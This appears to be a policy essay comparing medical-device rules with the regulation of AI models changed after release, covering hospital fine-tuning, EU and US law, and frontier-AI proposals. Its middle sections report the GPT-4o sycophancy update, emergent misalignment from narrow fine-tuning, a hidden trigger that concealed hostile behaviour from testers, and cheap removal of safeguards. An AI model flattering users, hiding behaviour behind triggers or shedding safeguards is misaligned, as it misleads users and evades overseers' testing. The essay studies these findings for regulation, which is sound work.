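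Testing every situation is impossible. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they take a particular drug, already give more than a million combinations. Patients can also describe each combination in many ways, and the same question may get a different answer the second time.

The maker can narrow the problem by limiting the device's output. It could block all drug advice, or follow UpDoc's approach and use the language model only for conversation. Such limits make the criteria easier to write, but they also make the device less useful, and the FDA's proposed tests count refusing too many reasonable questions as a failure.

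Lenz criticises the FDA's paper for not explaining how makers should derive acceptance criteria for such varied outputs, and argues that this question should come before any discussion of how to assess them. A change control plan is also difficult when a supplier controls the model, because the maker is supposed to list specific updates but doesn't know what the supplier will change. The maker could instead propose to accept any new version that passes a fixed set of tests, but the tests would have to catch faults that neither the maker nor the FDA had anticipated.

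### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that companies, patients and health professionals all commented. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective rules for placing a device on them. It worries that without such rules, a small difference in wording could lead to very different requirements, and companies would design products to stay just below a threshold. It also opposes using the grid to decide a device's legal class, or treating a device as riskier merely because patients use it.

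The Chamber prefers testing specific tasks to a general assessment of "competency", a word it thinks could imply human-like ability. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the FDA would also choose tests to suit each device's intended use.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They argue that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. That is persuasive when one company builds the whole product. But when a device maker uses another company's model, the maker can test the finished device while only the supplier knows what changed in the model, so "the developer" could mean either company. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, has also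 called for risk-based oversight.

The sharpest disagreement is over the FDA's suggestion that it might accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that pre-market studies test one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells services to such companies, so it would benefit from a faster route to market.

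The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, urged the FDA to keep rigorous review before sale and strengthen monitoring, according to Targeted News Service. That approach seems safer for devices that run on a model rented from a supplier. If the supplier can replace the model at any time, monitoring data on the old version may be of little use in judging the new one.

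Similar disagreements followed the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that the industry group AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

### When a hospital becomes a manufacturer

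A hospital can build its own model, fine-tune one it has bought by training it further on local patients, or recalibrate it by adjusting its scores to match local results. Suppose a sepsis model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20%, but only 100 of them develop sepsis. Correcting the score to 10% makes it more accurate, but if staff respond only to scores above 15%, none of these patients now triggers an alarm, including the 100 who develop sepsis. Even a simple correction can therefore change care unless the hospital also reviews its alarm threshold.

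US law does not clearly settle when a hospital that makes such changes becomes a manufacturer. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice don't have to register with the FDA, and so generally don't have to file a 510(k). This exemption covers a cardiologist who writes a program for their own patients, but it may not cover a hospital that gives a model to 2,000 doctors, because it refers to practitioners, not institutions.

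Precedents differ on whether hospitals and laboratories must meet the requirements for device manufacturers. In 2000 the FDA said it would hold hospitals that reprocess single-use devices to the same requirements as manufacturers. But in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated tests designed and run within a single laboratory as devices, reasoning that such tests were professional services. A hospital might argue that its own model is also a professional service, although software can legally be a device by itself.

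US quality rules offer a clearer test for a device the hospital has bought. They define a "remanufacturer" as anyone who does something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. A hospital that fine-tunes an X-ray model and raises its sensitivity from 88% to 92% could meet that definition even though its patients benefit.

The EU device regulation is more explicit about devices that a health institution makes and uses only internally. Article 5(5) exempts them from most of the regulation, including assessment by a notified body. The institution must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements and use an appropriate quality management system. It must also publish a declaration about the device, review experience from its use, and justify why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs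 at an appropriate level of performance. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

The condition about equivalent products can become harder to meet over time. A hospital might build a model because nothing suitable exists, then have to reconsider when a company starts selling one. The hospital's best evidence would be a comparison of both models on its own patients.

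Under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. Fine-tuning would often count as such a modification because it can change the performance the original maker documented. A hospital might be able to rely on Article 5(5) instead, but it would have to show why the unaltered product was not good enough.

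Article 25 of the AI Act adds a similar rule for high-risk systems. A hospital becomes the "provider" if it substantially modifies such a system, or if it gives another AI system, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Writing instructions that turn a chatbot into a medical tool could be enough. A model made and used under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices, since no notified body has to assess it. But the Act separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, so a hospital's own triage model could still be covered.

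| What the hospital does | United States | EU device regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a threshold within the range that the maker allows | Ordinary use | Ordinary use | Ordinary use |
| Fine-tunes a model it bought | May be a remanufacturer | Manufacturer's duties if compliance may be affected, unless Article 5(5) applies | Provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system |
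| Builds a model for its own patients | Unclear | Exempt from most rules if it meets Article 5(5) | Depends on whether the model is high-risk |
| Sells its model to other hospitals | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Provider if the model is high-risk |

Local changes also complicate the reporting of harm. If a fine-tuned model misses a collapsed lung, the hospital may report the product under the original maker's name and device identifier. The maker would then test its own version and find nothing wrong. Investigators would need the hospital's record of what it changed and when, but a US hospital that doesn't regard itself as a manufacturer may not keep one.

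### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* that Congress write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

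There is a good case for treating these models differently. A commercial maker has to worry that an update will help one hospital and harm another, as happened when researchers retrained pneumothorax models on X-rays from a second hospital. A medical centre that uses the model only for its own patients doesn't have that problem. It also holds the patients' later diagnoses and the software logs, which makers often struggle to obtain, and it can switch the model off without organising a recall.

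One objection is that the same institution would build the model, judge it and depend on it. Its researchers may be reluctant to report that their own work has failed. Even a careful hospital may see too few cases to notice that a model has become less accurate. One that sees 50 collapsed lungs a year could take more than a decade to detect a four-point fall in sensitivity. Independent testing before release and pooled monitoring across centres would reduce both problems but bring back some of the cost and delay that a separate framework might avoid.

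The boundary could also be hard to enforce. A company might develop its product inside a partner hospital to benefit from lighter rules, then sell it elsewhere. Congress could require commercial authorisation before a model is used outside the institution that built it, but smaller hospitals without their own AI teams would have to wait for models that patients at academic centres already had. If Congress let centres share models freely, other hospitals would use them with patients and equipment that the builders had never tested them on. That risk is the main reason for regulating commercial devices more strictly.

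## What device rules show about other AI models changed after release

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, also change after release. Their developers retrain them, other companies fine-tune them, and researchers have developed ways to edit single facts stored in a model's weights. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a regulator's permission for such changes unless the model is part of a product, such as a medical device, that has its own rules. The laws that do apply mostly require developers to assess or describe a changed model themselves.

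### What governs a changed model now

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator, and presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold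 is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Very little fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the modifier must then notify the Commission.

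The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. However heavily a company retrains its own model, the law treats it as the same model. An earlier draft would have counted a developer's own changes above 3 × 10²¹ FLOP as a distinct model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The EU instead relies on duties that continue throughout the model's life to catch a harmful update.

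The EU's code of practice sets out those duties in more detail for systemic-risk models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks. It updates the report if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. It also generally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months.

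California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

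New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely, so its rules for modified models should be much the same. However, large developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

A US device maker without a change control plan also decides for itself whether an update is significant, but if it is, the maker has to wait for the FDA to authorize it. Under SB 53 and the EU code, an AI developer only has to complete its own assessment or disclosure.

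### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had already released five major updates since launching the model in May 2024. The new one combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal (a score the model is trained to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

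Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a model's tendency to please users even when it shouldn't). The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the favourable results. The company's specification for its models contained a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Device quality rules require a maker to verify that a changed product still meets its specification, so under them OpenAI would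 have needed a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI counted users' approval as a sign that the model was ready, but this was also weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings. The same problem arises when an X-ray model is tested on cases labeled by specialists who make the same mistakes as the model.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not working as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The faulty version was in full use for only about three days, but it could have reached more people in that time than most medical devices ever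 do.

### Narrow fine-tuning with wide effects

OpenAI had changed several things at once, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

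The researchers also tested possible explanations. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not change when the user in the examples requested the code for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, not just on the code or the amount of training.

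In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and almost never without it. A tester who didn't know about the marker would probably have judged the model safe.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on ordinary, harmless instruction data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Training on ten harmful examples had a larger effect, removing many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that editing a single fact could sometimes ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Other researchers later traced many of these collapses to how programmers had implemented the editing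 method, so this particular danger may be avoidable.

These findings are a problem for any rule that uses the size of a change to predict its effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and another company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. Both use roughly the same compute per token, so the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute would be about 6 trillion tokens, two million times more than the company used. The fine-tuning could make the model hostile, but the company would not become a provider under that threshold. The Commission's underlying test, a significant change in capabilities or risk, could still cover such a case, but a company has little reason to check for such a change when its compute is so far below the threshold.

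The FDA's test for devices is better in this respect, because it depends on a change's possible effect rather than its size. But the maker has to predict that effect before it knows whether the rule applies. The maker of an X-ray model can usually predict it, since the model has only a few outputs. The company that fine-tuned the coding model might check only the code the model writes and never ask it about anything else.

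A safer rule would require a short, standard set of safety tests after every change, with a full assessment only if the results shift. Automated tests cost far less than a clinical study, so even small companies could afford them. But they would miss a hidden trigger like the one in the experiment. Harmful side effects are at least sometimes easy to reverse. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that retraining a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples made it behave well again.

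### Testing the analogy part by part

A medical device's intended use determines which patients to include in testing, which errors to count and when a change goes beyond the authorised product. A general-purpose model has no equivalent boundary, so a new skill might count as an improvement, a new product or a new danger. Users often discover such skills before the developer does.

A device maker's plan for future changes must list both the changes and their effects. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have listed its planned changes, including the use of thumbs-up ratings, but not their effect, which it learned about only after release. The update could therefore have met half of the requirement and still done the same harm. Listing changes would be more useful for notifying people. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it has since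 promised to explain even small changes.

The approach used for medical devices works better for AI products with a narrow use. A bank that uses a general-purpose model only to sort customers' complaints can list the updates it will accept and test each one, much as a device maker would. The model's supplier can't do this for every customer's product.

A developer could set a fixed acceptance criterion for sycophancy. For example, it could write 1,000 conversations in which the user proposes something plainly unwise, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and require the new version to agree in no more than 1% of them. With such a limit set in advance, OpenAI would have had to withhold the update if the new version exceeded it.

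To set fixed criteria for releasing an update, a developer must know which behaviour to measure. OpenAI already had tests that could block a release, but they focused mainly on malicious users. Its experts noticed something the tests didn't measure, and the company now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the test results are good. This makes sense for a general-purpose model if the fixed criteria remain a minimum, so that staff can use their judgement to stop an update that passed but not to release one that failed.

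For the most serious risks, developers and legislators have started to define what a model must not be able to do, rather than what it is for. The June 2026 framework from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control among the risks that developers would have to test for. This gives evaluators something specific to measure, but a model that becomes more flattering or gives worse medical advice could pass all of those tests.

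Comparison with the original version transfers well from devices to other AI models, because a developer can put the same questions to the old and new versions in hours, without waiting for patients' diagnoses. Comparing the new version with both the original and the latest release would reveal a slow decline in honesty or caution, just as it reveals a slow decline in a device's sensitivity. Grading the answers is hard, since two different answers to a question about grief might both be good.

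Rare faults are also harder to accept at this scale. Suppose an updated model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations, a fault most tests would miss. If 500 million people each have one conversation with it a week, it gives 5,000 dangerous answers a week.

SB 53 requires incident reports for a much narrower set of events than device rules do, mainly deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the GPT-4o update under it. EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that reading that definition too literally could defeat the purpose of reporting.

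A broader reporting duty would face the same difficulty as reporting for diagnostic AI. Someone who quits a job after a chatbot praises the idea has no obvious malfunction to report, and may have quit anyway. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor its use directly. OpenAI found the GPT-4o fault in about two days, whereas the maker of an X-ray model might need a month to detect a four-point fall in sensitivity, even with every diagnosis available. The GPT-4o fault was probably much larger and easier to see, so this doesn't show that developers would catch subtle faults quickly.

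OpenAI restored the earlier version of its model for everyone in about a day. Few device makers could do that, since hospitals often choose when to install software. But a developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies or control versions that other companies have fine-tuned. A developer that used a faulty model to help train the next one would also have to check whether the fault had carried over, because restoring an earlier version would not remove it from the new model.

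### Amodei's legislative outline

That last risk is one reason some proposals cover a model before it goes on sale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out five principles for a US law on the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

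Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes how the proposed rules would work. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

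A waiting period is a weaker safeguard than an acceptance criterion because it ends on schedule whatever the testers find. Amodei's fifth principle goes further than a waiting period because, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, it would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if their safety and security had not improved to match. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria in similar proposals and decide that a model was safe enough. He also doubts that a ban on self-improving AI could work without a clear definition, since companies already use coding agents to improve their training software.

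The main objection is regulatory capture, where large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs because they sell a single family of models. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that this doesn't work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise".

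Amodei's proposals target companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the objection. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A start-up that fine-tunes a model for accountants would be exempt. But Sacks said a later Anthropic draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the compute threshold, because more companies will exceed it as computing gets cheaper, but revenue and spending thresholds would exclude many of them.

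Exempting small custom models carries its own risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain, and the fine-tuning experiments support that worry. As a compromise, regulators could require the original developer to test the versions that customers fine-tune through its own service. That would spare small companies most of the expense, but it wouldn't cover models whose weights are public.

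Others doubt Amodei for the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that complying with a new law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. US device law protects manufacturers more than that, since premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law.

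### The case for and against FDA-style approval

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI in a podcast interview in October 2026. In the interview, also covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Hinton pointed out that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars. He thinks AI companies should face at least that requirement.

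Stein and Dunlop made a fuller case in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They argued that developers should have to prove safety at several points in a model's life, and that regulators should examine the evidence directly. Their strongest point is about the burden of proof, which today usually falls on outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

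Some US legislators want to go further than the FDA does. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require federal permission to work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A new department would define that term and could adjust it as the technology advanced. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models after they are developed.

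*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI poorly. The regulated product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies share the work of building and deploying a model. Changes after release make the product even harder to define, because an approval would have to specify which of many versions it covered. Device regulators have partly solved this with version numbers and change control plans, but those depend on knowing what each version is for. Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods and experience with other rules to reduce some of these obstacles, which they don't regard as permanent.

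Delay is a serious objection to reviewing every update. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-4o's first five major updates one after another, and each had needed a 151-day review, the median for an AI-enabled device in 2024, the reviews alone would have taken more than two years. A regulator could avoid most of this delay by reviewing only large gains in capability and letting developers release other updates that passed agreed tests. But that approach would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI regarded as fairly subtle.

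A slow regulator can also make approval meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a federal body to evaluate frontier models before release. The body couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the evaluator's staff and tools. Because there are roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, the institute thinks the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors.

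Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about control by the White House than about capture by industry. He favours independent standards and audits that build on companies' existing safety systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a similar option, a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body might hire experts more easily than an agency. But if the companies it assessed also paid for it, it would have the same conflict of interest as Europe's notified bodies.

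Lorica would rather govern AI through the existing laws for each industry. Regulators would then judge products with a narrow purpose, which is what makes device regulation workable. A health regulator would judge a heart app and a financial regulator would judge a lending tool, whichever model the product used. But neither regulator would be responsible for a model that helps someone attack a power grid, or for one that its developer uses only internally.
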